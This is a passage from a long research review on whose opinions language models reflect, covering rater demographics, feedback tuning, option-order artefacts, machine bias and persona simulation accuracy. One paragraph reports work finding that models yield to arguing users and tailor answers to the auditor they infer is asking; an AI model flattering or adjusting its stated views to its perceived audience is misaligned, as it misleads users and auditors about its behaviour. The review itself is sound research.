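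Text-davinci-003 tended to settle on the most common answers among liberals and moderates. None of the other eight models did this. Santurkar and colleagues wrote that text-davinci-003 came to "almost embody caricatures" of the groups it was closest to.

Liu and colleagues suspect a similar cause in the cases where a model's values were far from those of every age group. They suggest, but did not test, that training on human preferences gives models extreme positions, such as extreme atheism, whereas people's preferences are subtler.

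The narrowing also occurs when models role-play members of a group. Gong and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to answer 84 political questions as a member of each of 20 groups defined by race, gender and ideology, and repeated each request 20 times. The answers were consistently less varied than those of real people in the same group. When the researchers instead asked the model to estimate the percentage of the group choosing each option, the spread was about right or slightly too wide. The model evidently had information about disagreement within each group that its individual answers did not reflect.

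*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) found the same narrowing in a simulation of attitudes to retirement and money. When asked whether they consider carefully if they can afford something before buying it, simulated people described only by demographic traits clustered on the most common answer. Adding a person's answers to other survey questions to the description made the simulated population more varied.

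### What the later training changes

Santurkar named three possible sources for these skews: the people who wrote the training text, the annotators who judged the models' answers, and the companies that made the models. The best evidence for telling them apart comes from comparing a base model with the version its developer tuned on feedback.

In the 2023 study, part of the difference between davinci and OpenAI's later models could come from different base models rather than from further training. OpenAI made text-davinci-002 from code-davinci-002, a base model the study did not test, and text-davinci-003 is an improved version of text-davinci-002.

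Aldahoul and colleagues compared base models with their tuned versions in three families: Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and Falcon 3, from a research institute in Abu Dhabi. They asked each version the voter survey's questions ten times, five with "support" listed first and five with "oppose" first. They dropped a fourth family, Mistral Nemo, because its base model always chose whichever answer came first.

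The base models were mostly near the political centre. On the scale for the 2022 survey, the later training moved Qwen 3.4 points to the left and Falcon 2.9. Llama, which started furthest to the left, moved 1.0. All three finished at around −2.75, compared with an average of −3.06 for strong Democrats. The base models had mixed liberal and conservative answers at least as much as the median voter, but the tuned versions mixed them about as little as strong partisans.

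For these three families, the later training caused most of the political lean. The experiment does not show which part of the training was responsible, because developers combine example answers, ratings and their own rules. Aldahoul and colleagues also did not report the change by income, education or age. Running the same pairs on a survey that records those traits would show whether the shift towards richer and more educated people in 2023 was a general effect or specific to one company.

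The three results are similar even though the models' developers are in the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates. Each model could have taken on the views of its raters, but only if the developers all found raters with much the same politics. Shared training data or similar ideas about what makes a good answer would also explain the similarity.

### Who writes the text

The evidence on training text is more indirect. In 2023, the base models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs most closely matched the opinions of very similar groups of people. Santurkar and colleagues suggest this is because both companies trained on snapshots of the internet, so their models imitated similar pools of writers. The researchers had no data on those writers' age, education or income, and they did not train models on different texts to see whether the results would change.

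The finding on age best fits the explanation that these differences come from training data. Base models, which aren't trained on human ratings, already expressed opinions far from those of people over 65, so annotators can't have caused that distance, even if they added to it later. If older people are underrepresented among the writers of internet text, a model trained on that text would reproduce fewer of their opinions.

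It is harder to see why internet text would bring a model closer to people with low incomes and little education, who don't obviously write most of it. The result might depend less on who wrote the text than on how evenly the model spreads its answers. A base model that spreads them fairly evenly will score as close to any group whose own answers are evenly spread, and some critics argue that many of these findings are artefacts of this kind.

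### Who rates the answers

The most detailed public account of the raters is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI found the raters, all contractors, through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) puts their number at about 40. OpenAI sent them a voluntary, anonymous survey about themselves, and 19 replied.

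The 19 people who replied to the InstructGPT survey were, in Santurkar and colleagues' summary, predominantly young, white or Southeast Asian, and educated to degree level, with almost nobody aged 65 or over. Each person counts for more than 5% of the total, so one or two can noticeably change the percentages. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), reports that its raters had a range of ages and educational backgrounds and were more likely than not to be white and American.

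Santurkar and colleagues note that these raters resemble the groups that OpenAI's feedback-tuned models were closest to. They also warn against reading too much into the resemblance, because the data and raters behind OpenAI's commercial models were not public. The evidence is a correlation between raters and models at one company. None of these studies trained one copy of a base model on graduates' ratings and another on ratings by people without degrees, then compared the results.

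The content of the training data is another reason for caution. The raters mostly judged everyday requests, such as rewriting an email or listing ideas for a story. Among the prompts that OpenAI labelled for these features in the data it used to learn its raters' preferences, about 8% asked for opinionated content and about 1% for a moral judgement. The raters' social views could have changed a model's answers on gun control or religion only if this small share had a large influence or the model generalized from judgements about other things, such as tone.

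A few dozen people made between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. They ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and ranking four answers produces six comparisons between pairs, while ranking nine produces 36. Since the launch of ChatGPT, OpenAI has also been able to collect feedback from users, who were in 193 countries by January 2024, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. That makes the potential pool of raters far more diverse, but it doesn't show which users rate answers or how much weight the company gives their ratings.

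### How ratings shift and narrow a model's answers

The link to real raters is unproven, but the example below uses invented figures to show how an unrepresentative group of raters would, in principle, affect a model.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and graduates prefer A 70% of the time while everyone else prefers it 40% of the time. In a population that is 40% graduates, A wins 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 40% = 52% of comparisons. If 80% of the raters are graduates, it wins 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%.

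Developers commonly turn such comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that is also used to rank chess players. It gives each answer a number, called its reward, such that the gap between two rewards determines how often one answer beats the other:

**share preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))**

The reward gap is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A. When 80% of the raters are graduates, the odds are 64 to 36, or 1.78, and the gap is 0.575. When the raters match the population, the odds are 52 to 48, or 1.08, and the gap is 0.080. Each reward is an average over everyone in the pool, so it doesn't show which raters preferred A or that preferences differed by education.

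The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high rewards. To stop the model from drifting into nonsense that happens to score well, the developer subtracts a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. A number called the penalty weight determines how much this counts. If training runs until it can improve no further, the result is:

**new odds on A = old odds on A × e^(reward gap ÷ penalty weight)**

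Suppose the model initially gives A and B equally often, so the old odds are 1. With a penalty weight of 1, the new odds equal the raters' odds, so the model gives A as often as the raters prefer it. With a weight of 0.1, the new odds are the raters' odds raised to the tenth power.

| Raters | Prefer A | Odds on A | Odds to the tenth power | Model gives A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% graduates | 64% | 1.78 | 315 | 99.7% |
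| 40% graduates, like the population | 52% | 1.08 | 2.23 | 69% |

For the model in the first row, having too many graduates among the raters moved the target from 52% to 64%, and the low penalty weight then turned that 64% preference into near certainty. The model ends up 30 percentage points from graduates and 60 from everyone else, so it is skewed towards graduates but a poor match for both groups. Santurkar and colleagues found the same combination in text-davinci-003.

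The second row shows that representative raters would not be enough to make a model representative. When the raters exactly match the population, the trained model gives A 69% of the time, although the population prefers A only 52% of the time. The 69% happens to be almost exactly the graduates' figure, so a survey test would find a strong skew towards graduates even though they were not overrepresented among the raters. To reproduce the population's 52%, a developer would have to change the penalty or the training method as well as the raters.

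Real training differs from this example. Developers usually stop before a model reaches the end point, and judgements on one question affect answers to others. A rater may also prefer an answer they disagree with because it is clearer or more polite. The example therefore shows that a modest imbalance among raters can produce a large skew, but not that this happened at OpenAI.

The models in the 2023 study give some reason to treat the shift and the narrowing as separate effects. Santurkar and colleagues list text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 as trained on answers written by people, without reinforcement learning, and text-davinci-003 as trained with reinforcement learning. All three were closest to liberal, richer and more educated people, but only text-davinci-003 collapsed to the most common views of particular groups. Training on written examples may be enough to change which group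 a model resembles, while training against a reward may cause the narrowing.

### What the company decides

Company policy is the least studied of the three possible causes. In a regression across their models, Aldahoul and colleagues found that xAI's Grok models were the most conservative on average, and that models from non-profit developers leaned further towards the Democrats than those from companies. But each developer also chooses its own training text and raters, so these differences can't be attributed to policy alone.

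It may be impossible in practice to separate a company's influence from that of its raters, because the company chooses the raters and tells them what to reward. OpenAI told the InstructGPT raters to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness during training. It also chose them partly for agreeing with its researchers. Applicants flagged potentially sensitive text, including political text, and ranked answers to the same prompt by quality. OpenAI used 75% agreement with its researchers as a rough cutoff for both tasks.

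Screening of this kind could unintentionally skew the raters by education. If graduates are more likely than others to share the researchers' sense of what is offensive or well argued, a larger share of them will pass. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI could not legally choose contractors by demographic group, so it could not have corrected such an imbalance with quotas. It surveyed only the raters it had hired, so the survey can't show whether the screening selected people who were younger or better educated than the applicants overall.

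## Whether the differences come from the model or from the test

Training text, raters and company policy can explain a skew in a model's opinions only if the model really has one. A model that ignored the questions on a multiple-choice test and responded only to the letters, order and fixed list of answers would still match some groups' answers more closely than others'. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) argue in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* that this effect accounts for much of what earlier studies found.

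### The pull towards "A"

"Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models" tested 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. The questions cover facts such as sex, schooling, health insurance and work, and the 2019 data contain the answers of about 3.2 million people. On some questions, such as sex, Americans divide almost equally, while on others, such as whether a person has given birth in the past 12 months, most answer "no". A model that had learned about the population should spread its probability across the answers to the first kind of question and concentrate it on one answer to the second. Instead, each base model spread its probability about equally on both kinds, and the amount of spread depended on the model's size.

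To find out why, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rearranged the answers while keeping the letters in alphabetical order, so that "male" was sometimes A and sometimes B. If the letters don't affect a model's choice, A should receive half the probability on average when there are two options, and a quarter when there are four. They call any excess over that share A-bias. All the models had substantial A-bias. It was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer, some of which almost always chose A. Feedback-tuned models had about as much as base models. Reversing the two answers to the question about sex could change GPT-2's answers from mostly male to mostly female.

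Small models favoured the option labelled "A" more because of the letter than because it came first in the list. The researchers suspected that this was because "A" often begins an English sentence. When they replaced the label "B" with "I", which begins sentences even more often, the small models switched to "I". Labels such as R, S and N somewhat reduced the bias towards particular letters but increased the bias towards particular positions, so relabelling the options does not solve the problem.

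### What remains after shuffling

Averaging a model's answers over every possible order of the choices cancels both effects, because each answer then appears under each letter equally often. The base models' averaged answers were split almost evenly on every question, whatever the model's size. The feedback-tuned models' answers varied more between questions but were still more evenly spread than those in the census. Tuning clearly brought answers closer to the census only in models above 70 billion parameters. GPT-4 came closest, but it was nearer to the census than to an even split on only six of the 25 questions.

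An even split is a sensible answer about the sex of a person whom the prompt doesn't describe, but it is a poor answer about recent births and would poorly imitate any group with a clear majority view. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then tested models on the Pew questions behind OpinionQA, using the same 60 groups and scoring formula. Every model's answers were closer to an even split than to any group's answers. Groups whose own answers were more evenly spread tended to score higher.

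This closely matches the 2023 results for base models. Answers to the Pew questions are split most evenly among people on low incomes, compared with other income groups, among moderates, compared with other ideological groups, and among Protestants and Roman Catholics, compared with other religious groups. Santurkar and colleagues reported that base models were closest to these same groups. Answers are split least evenly among people aged 65 or over, compared with other age groups, and among widowed people, compared with other marital groups. Santurkar and colleagues reported that models represented both groups poorly. Random answers would have produced the same list regardless of who wrote the training text.

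### How a model with no views acquires a skew

The two invented groups from the earlier worked example show how this happens. On a question with four ordered options, postgraduates split 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and people with a high school education or less split 25%, 30%, 25% and 20%. Suppose a model always puts 70% on the option labelled A and 10% on each of the others.

| Order of the options | Score with postgraduates | Score with high school or less | Apparent skew |
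|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.92 | 0.73 | Postgraduates, by 0.18 |
| Reversed | 0.45 | 0.67 | High school or less, by 0.22 |
| Average of all orders | 0.75 | 0.97 | High school or less, by 0.22 |

In the original order, the model's answers seem to reflect postgraduates' opinions because the answer postgraduates favour comes first. Reversing the options reverses the skew. Shuffling them removes the effect of the option letters and leaves 25% on each option, which is almost exactly how the less educated group answers. The model then scores 0.97 with that group, although its answers have nothing to do with their opinions.

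Random answers can also hide a real lean. If a model's answers were an equal mix of the postgraduates' distribution and an even split across the options, it would score 0.88 with postgraduates and 0.91 with the less educated group. The test would show a skew toward the less educated group, even though everything the model had learned about the question came from postgraduates.

### Replies to the objection

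Santurkar and colleagues had also repeated their analysis with the options in different orders, and reported that their results held. This makes it unlikely that the option letters alone produced the results. It doesn't answer the rest of the objection, because random answers look the same in every order, so reordering the options wouldn't remove a skew that comes from them.

The exceptions in the Pew re-analysis give the original study more support. Before Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues shuffled the answer options, the evenness of a group's answers did not predict its score with Llama 2 70B Chat or the two Llama 3 Instruct models, which had used the most computing power in training. They conclude that evenness explained the ranking for all the models after shuffling, but they left OpenAI's models out of this part of the work because of the cost. They suggest that the shift towards richer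 and more educated people after feedback tuning could also be an artefact, though they did not test the models in which Santurkar and colleagues found it.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) offers some indirect support for the objection. It compares reward models, which rate answers during feedback tuning, with the groups in OpinionQA, and reports that each group ranked similarly with every reward model. This could be because the ranking depends on how evenly the groups answered, but it could also be because the reward models learned from similar human judgements.

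Later tests suggest that the order of the options has little effect on how most larger models answer. Aldahoul and colleagues shuffled the answers for 31 models and measured how consistently each model answered using Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On the questions from the 2022 voter survey, 26 of the 31 scored above 0.75, and the median was 0.88. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, scored about zero. A model choosing at random or by letter would score no higher than that, so most of these models were responding to the content of the questions.

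These were mainly models from 2024 and 2025, answering as voters. The researchers also set the software to favour the most probable answer, which can stay the same in every order even if it is only slightly more probable than the others. High agreement therefore rules out A-bias as the main influence, but does not show how evenly a model spreads probability across the answers. For newer models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, the researchers tested wording instead. When they replaced "pretend" with "imagine" or similar verbs, the new answers agreed with the originals at an average of 0.77 on a related scale, Cohen's kappa.

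Small models' answers still depend heavily on the order of the options. When *Beyond Marginal Distributions* reversed the answer scale for Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with under four billion parameters, the average answer moved by about a fifth of the scale. The model favoured options later in the list, the opposite of a preference for A. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* tested three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 158 OpinionQA questions about gender and found large order effects in all three. No single order gave the closest match to the public's answers for every model, but putting "Refused" first generally made the match worse.

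### Which of the 2023 findings survive

The base models did score highest with people on low incomes and with little education. But this doesn't show that the models had absorbed those people's opinions, because near-random answers are a simpler explanation that also fits models from other companies.

For the same reason, the base models' distance from people over 65 is weaker evidence than it first appears. A model that had learned nothing from any writer would be just as far from the age group with the least even answers, so the distance may not mean that internet text contains too little from older writers. Liu and colleagues' rankings by age have a similar weakness. The rankings are based on average answers, and random answers average out at the middle of the scale, so for a model that answered at random, the age group nearest the middle would rank first.

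The results for OpenAI's feedback-tuned models are harder to dismiss, because text-davinci-003 put nearly all its probability on one option for most questions, which is far from an even split. But the shift towards richer and more educated people could still be partly an effect of this concentration. In the invented example, a model that always gave option 2, the most common answer in the less educated group, would score 0.70 with that group but 0.75 with postgraduates, because postgraduates' answers are bunched more tightly around the same part of the scale. If richer and more educated people generally give less even answers to the Pew questions, a model could move towards them simply by putting more of its probability on one option.

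The results for age suggest that this can't be the whole explanation. People over 65 spread their answers across the options less evenly than any other age group, so a model that settled on common answers should have matched them well. Text-davinci-003 matched them badly, which suggests that it often settled on answers older people tend not to give, so the difference of opinion is probably real. The political lean of tuned models also looks real, since Aldahoul and colleagues balanced the order of the options when they measured it. For income and education, the direction of the 2023 result is plausible but its size is uncertain.

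A test can show a broad lean across models even when it can't reliably place a particular model. Nguyen and Ahmad placed models on a map of cultural values and found that the noise from sampling and wording exceeded the spread between models for 49 of 117 model-question pairs. Changing the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries. But every model they could place was still in the self-expression half of the map, where earlier work had put OpenAI's models.

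### Machine bias

In *Machine Bias*, Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025) accept that models misrepresent people but deny that they consistently favour anyone. *Synthetic social data* (2025) uses the term "social bias hypothesis" for the view they reject, that models mainly reflect the perspectives of dominant groups.

Boelaert and colleagues used four questions from the World Values Survey, on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people. They divided respondents by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status, and merged the rarest combinations until each group had at least 20 people. This gave 687 groups for three of the questions. They described members of each group to a model in an interview format, then compared its answers with the real group's, using the same distance measure as the representativeness score.

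The models did worse than a simple statistical prediction from the demographic traits, and only slightly better than survey answers assigned to groups at random. They also gave nearly everyone the same answers. For Mistral's open model Mixtral 8x7B, the typical distance between two simulated groups on happiness was 0.033, compared with 0.115 between two real groups. A model's error for a group depended mostly on how far that group was from the model's average answer. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and question, this distance explained more of the error than the group's demographic traits did.

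Boelaert and colleagues found that the direction of a model's errors varied at random between topics, a pattern they named machine bias. For example, a model that portrayed almost everyone as fairly happy and not very religious would look accurate about contented people on a question about happiness, and about secular people on a question about religion.

The entropy objection and machine bias are compatible because they concern different kinds of variation. The entropy objection is that a model's answers are too evenly spread within a single set, while machine bias is mainly that they vary too little from one simulated group to another. A model could give every group the same even split or the same near-certain answer. In both cases, the groups whose own answers happened to be closest to the model's would seem well represented.

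### Do models know which groups are alike?

da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, reproduced these results in September 2026 from the original model outputs. They then extended the test to six open models, and versions of them tuned on survey answers from Germany or Mexico, and to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Counting each version, question and method of getting an answer separately, they had 164 combinations.

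Median accuracy was about 0.83, where accuracy is one minus the average distance between each real group and its simulated counterpart. A baseline that gave every group the same answer, the average of all the groups in the survey, scored between 0.85 and 0.92 depending on the question. It did at least as well as the model in 157 of the 164 combinations.

da Silva and colleagues therefore also measured what they call structure, which is whether the groups that resemble each other in the survey also resemble each other in the model's answers. They calculated the distance between every pair of real groups, did the same for the simulated groups, and took the rank correlation between the two lists. A structure score of 1 means that the pairs come in the same order from most alike to least alike. Zero means that the model's list is no guide to the real one, and negative correlations also count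 as zero.

Pew's figures for Americans who say that most people can be trusted can illustrate the difference. The two columns on the right are invented.

| | Survey | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master's or higher | 52% | 45% | 40% |
| Bachelor's | 44% | 30% | 40% |
| High school or less | 25% | 42% | 40% |
| **Accuracy** | | **0.87** | **0.90** |
| **Structure** | | **0** | **0** |

In the survey, the two groups of graduates are the most alike, and the master's and high school groups are the furthest apart. Model X reverses this pattern. Model Y does not distinguish between the groups and is slightly more accurate than Model X as a result. A researcher could not use either model to find out which groups think alike.

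The median structure score across the 164 combinations was about 0.06. Too little variation was only part of the problem. Of 52 combinations that used models as their developers released them, nine exaggerated the differences between groups, and only one of those nine had a correlation above 0.1. The models' answers changed with the description of the person, but not in the way real people's answers differ.

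The score may somewhat understate the models' accuracy. When a group has 20 respondents, much of its difference from another group is due to chance, so even a perfect model would score below 1. This could explain part of the gap, but it would not make models less accurate than a constant prediction.

#### What these studies can show about default answers

Both studies used role-played answers rather than the model's default ones. If describing a person hardly changes the answer, the default is probably near the role-played average, and the group closest to the default may well vary by topic. This is an inference, though, because an interview format could shift every group's answers in the same direction, moving the role-played average away from the default.

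Neither study grouped people by income, and four questions are too few to establish that a model's answers are no closer to one group's than another's. A model could be closer to graduates on 60% of topics, and its answers to four questions could still look random. Most models in the OpinionQA study had low consistency, which fits machine bias. OpenAI's models trained with reinforcement learning had a more consistent skew by education, which does not fit it.

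Other researchers have found larger errors for some groups than for others. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of attempts to replace survey respondents with models, cites several studies that, like Boelaert and colleagues, found too little variation, as well as evidence that simulations may be less accurate for older people and historically disadvantaged groups. In da Silva and colleagues' study, the combined score, which includes accuracy and structure, differed by 0.29 on average between the best- and worst-scoring age groups, but by only 0.05 between men and women.

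### Lettered choices and written answers

The letter a model gives the highest probability on a multiple-choice question may not match the answer it would write. *My Answer is C* (2024) compares the two, partly on OpinionQA questions, and reports frequent mismatches, some because the model refused to answer in its text. On a test of general knowledge, the two differed 51% of the time for Llama 2 7B Chat. *Look at the Text* (2024) finds that written answers are more robust than letter probabilities. The 2023 scores came from letter probabilities, so for some feedback-tuned models they may describe answers that users would never have seen.

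In those comparisons, the model still chose from a list of answers. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, also had a model respond in its own words. They showed Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, 2,000 social media posts by politicians in ten countries. For each post, the model answered five multiple-choice questions about whether it supported the position, then wrote a reply to the politician and a comment to accompany the quoted post. A second model classified the written responses as support, opposition, neutral or uncertain.

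In 27% of cases, fewer than four of the five multiple-choice answers agreed. The researchers excluded these cases, which should have made matches between formats more likely in the rest. Even so, the multiple-choice answer matched the reply in only 59.8% of the remaining 1,460 cases, and the comment in only 55.4%.

Many of these mismatches were not reversals of opinion. Osman and colleagues examined all three kinds of answer in 30 of them by hand. Of the 90 answers, 22 expressed support or opposition so weakly that they were hard to tell from neutral ones, ten missed the main point of the post, and nine said there was too little context. Five were refusals, all to multiple-choice questions. The second model mislabelled only three, although in a separate check it had mislabelled four of 35 replies and seven of 35 comments. Short posts full of unexplained references are also harder to judge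 than questions that Pew has tested on focus groups.

Results on survey questions are more encouraging. When *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* removed the options from its 158 OpinionQA questions, the answers of two of the three models stayed about as far from the American public's as before. The format mattered more when models rated their agreement with a statement on a numerical scale. Mistral 7B was the closest of the three to the public with lettered and free-form answers but the furthest away with ratings, partly because of how the researchers had to convert ratings into percentages. The paper compared the models with the public as a whole, so it doesn't show whether a model that leans towards one education group when choosing a letter would still do so when answering in prose. A model can also change its answers and remain equally far from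 the public.

Some models also have a habit of agreeing or disagreeing, which shuffling the answer options can't remove. Across the 107 debate topics in *MillStone* (2025), every model tested on the full set leaned towards the "pro" side. DictaLM, an Israeli model, never took a consistent stand against any political group's posts in the five countries for which Osman and colleagues report results. Other models lean towards "no". In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) asked nine leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums, and two of the models voted against 83–94% of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones. But on a questionnaire of 75 policy questions, models had agreed most with politicians on the left and least with those on the right. If young or well-educated people answer "yes" to a survey's questions more often than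 others do, a model's habit of agreeing will look like a preference for those groups' opinions.

Questionnaires differ from ordinary conversations in more than answer format. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) argues that making a model choose an answer for a neutral researcher "matches almost no actual deployment", because users argue back and models may yield. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), whose tests include 1,540 Pew questions put to six leading models, argues that a model's score partly reflects who it infers is asking, much as people's answers vary with the interviewer. Removing the lettered options would not remove that influence, because a long series of neutrally worded policy questions would still suggest that a researcher is asking.

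## Asking a model to answer as a member of a group

If a model's default answers are closer to graduates' than to those of people who left school early, the obvious remedy is to tell it which group to answer as. Developers who offer chatbot personas and researchers who use models in place of survey respondents rely on the model doing this accurately. Role-played answers could in principle match several groups that disagree, which a single default answer can't do.

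In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues asked models to answer 500 highly contested questions from OpinionQA as members of 22 groups. They specified the group in three ways: with an answer to an earlier survey question, a short self-description, and an instruction to pretend to be a member of the group. For each question, they kept whichever version brought the model's answers closest to the group's.

Most models moved somewhat closer to the groups, with OpenAI's base model ada as the exception. In most cases the match improved by about the same factor for every group, so the groups a model matched badly by default stayed behind. Even these gains are probably overstated, because the default prompt had one attempt at each question and the role instruction had three. Picking the best of the three also requires the group's real answers, which someone using a model instead of a survey doesn't have.

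Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, ran a broader test with 15 models and three surveys: OpinionQA, the World Values Survey and a global survey about science and health. For the five models in their main results, the way of asking changed the representativeness score far more than naming a group did. When they asked the same question five times and tallied the answers, the average score was 64.0%, whether or not the prompt named a group. When they asked the models to state a percentage for each option, the average was 80.1% without a group and 81.1% with one.

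Real survey data helped more reliably. Kambhatla and colleagues fitted a formula that moves a model's percentages closer to the survey's, which raised the 81.1 to 86.2. One to ten real results were usually enough to fit it. But the same formula applies to every group, so it mainly tones down extreme answers and adds no information about how graduates differ from other people.

### How far the answers move

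Robbani measured how the answers of Mistral 7B, a 2023 model, change when a prompt replaces one demographic identity with another. Each identity combined two traits, such as age and party. For a pair of groups, A and B, the test compares the model's answers as A and as B with the real answers of B. The model's answers as B were closer to the real ones than its answers as A by only about 0.004 on average, less than 2% of the total distance of about 0.37. For a version tuned to follow instructions, the figure was 3.9%. On one question, 18–29-year-olds and 50–64-year-olds differed by 11 percentage points in the survey, but switching between these ages in the prompt moved the model's answer by 1.7 points.

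The model did contain information about the groups. Robbani examined its activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer, and found places where groups with similar opinions had similar activations. A simple formula that predicted opinions from the activations in one such place came 21–31% closer to the survey than the model's own answers did. But a prediction that ignored the group and used the average of other groups' real answers to the question was more accurate. For groups defined by education and income, that average differed from the survey by 0.135, compared with 0.234 for a prediction from the activations.

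The 2% figure is a net gain in accuracy, so it would also be close to zero for a model whose answers changed a lot but in random directions. Newer models' answers do change a lot. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Sol whether South Korea should prioritize renewable-energy or recycling technology. With no persona, it chose renewables every time. When the prompts gave a Korean's sex, age, education and region, it chose renewables for 76% of the personas. When they also gave an occupation, a household and a life story, it did so for only 12%. Among real Koreans, 51% chose renewables.

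### Whether they move in the right direction

Jang and colleagues put eight such questions to six models, which answered as 640 invented Korean personas. Four questions concerned the environment and four concerned the country's low birth rate. Each offered two positions in random order, without letter labels. The researchers then compared pairs of groups, such as men and women or two age groups, to check whether the group that favoured a position more in the survey also favoured it more among the personas.

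Every model got fewer than half of the 110 comparisons right, with scores ranging from 29 to 51. GPT-6 Sol got 49 right and 51 backwards, with ten ties. Giving it the four demographic traits still brought its answers closer to the public's, reducing the average distance from 41 percentage points to 30. A role instruction can therefore bring a model's answers closer to those of people in general without making it any better at telling groups apart. This effect may partly explain the even gains that Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023.

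*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) reports much better results. Imam gave Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 a survey question, a population group and the national result, and asked what percentage of the group gave each answer. In the 382 cases where the group's actual percentage differed from the national one by more than sampling noise, the models got the direction of the difference right 79–83% of the time.

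Imam founded the company that sells a rival model, but that gives Imam no reason to overstate Claude's accuracy. A bigger concern is that the paper doesn't name its source surveys, so outsiders can't check whether the Claude models had seen the results in training.

### Why the results conflict

The two studies score unmoved answers differently, but this explains little of the conflict between their results. The Claude models gave exactly the national figure for 14–20% of the European differences, and Imam counts these as half right. Jang and colleagues give no credit for ties. The six models in the Korean study would score 32–51% if ties counted as half right, and the Claude models would still score about 70–76% if unmoved answers counted as wrong.

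Sampling noise doesn't explain much either. Imam leaves out differences that could be due to chance, while Jang and colleagues include many differences of five points or less, some of which might not appear in another survey. But GPT-6 Sol did no better on the 39 comparisons with a real gap of more than five points, getting 14 right and 19 backwards.

The tasks differ more. The Claude models started from the national figure and had to judge only how far a group departs from it and in which direction. Each Korean persona had to pick a side without a starting figure, and often nearly all of them picked the same one. When asked whether the government should promote flexible work for parents or raise the cap on parental-leave pay, 99% or 100% of GPT-6 Sol's personas in every group chose flexible work. With so little variation, the order of the groups depends on a handful of personas.

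Role-play does sometimes capture differences between groups. Jang and colleagues also had the six models play 498 people from a real 2017 poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Where support differed between groups by more than five points, the models usually identified the group that was more in favour. Their estimates of each group's support were still wrong by 10–32 points on average, depending on the model. Unlike the earlier profiles, these included the person's party. Nuclear power may also divide people along more familiar lines than a choice between two kinds of family policy.

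The European questions also seem to have been fairly predictable. Imam built a simple statistical model that assumed each group would differ from the national figure on new questions as it usually had on earlier ones. It got the direction of the difference right 76.8% of the time, a few percentage points below the Claude models. Much of the Claude models' success could come from these regular patterns.

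*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) summarizes another study, which compared models' answers with those of 67,201 people in 74 countries. The models reproduced most of the differences between demographic groups, but only about half of the cultural differences.

The choice of questions therefore probably explains much of the conflict. Asking for percentages probably helps too, but the size of that effect is unknown because none of these studies asked the same models the same questions both ways and compared the directions.

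### Which groups models predict worst

The Korean study gives the clearest figures by age and education. The table shows how many people and how many GPT-6 Sol personas in each group would put environmental protection ahead of economic growth. The last column gives the average error across all four environmental questions, in percentage points.

| Group | Survey | Personas | Average error, four questions |
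|---|---|---|---|
| Age 19–29 | 51% | 83% | 23 |
| Age 30–44 | 58% | 87% | 25 |
| Age 45–59 | 75% | 93% | 23 |
| Age 60 or over | 81% | 96% | 27 |
| Middle school or less | 87% | 86% | 32 |
| High school | 73% | 84% | 24 |
| College | 65% | 91% | 24 |
| Graduate school | 68% | 98% | 23 |

On this question, the personas' answers matched the survey's order for the four age groups but largely reversed it for education. Support was highest among survey respondents with the least schooling, but among the personas it was highest for those who had been to graduate school.

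The model's figure for people with the least schooling is almost exactly right here, but across the four questions its error is larger for them than for any other group. Two climate questions account for most of that error. When asked to choose between renewable energy and recycling, 64% of these people chose renewables, compared with 3% of their personas. A single question can therefore give a misleading idea of how well a model represents a group.

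The researchers built the personas so that education and age were unrelated, but in the survey, people with little schooling are probably older than average. When the researchers reweighted the personas to match the survey's mix of age, education, sex and region, the overall error on the environmental questions fell only from 25.0 to 24.2 points.

Other studies also suggest that models are less accurate for people with less education. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, trained six models, all now old, on the choices Brazilian volunteers made between policies during the 2022 presidential election. The models then predicted other volunteers' choices from their age, education, politics and similar details. All six were more accurate for people with a college education, even when the training data contained equal numbers of people with and without one. Three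 were also slightly more accurate for younger people. The experiment had only 267 participants, all volunteers, so the less educated among them may not be typical of Brazilians with less education.

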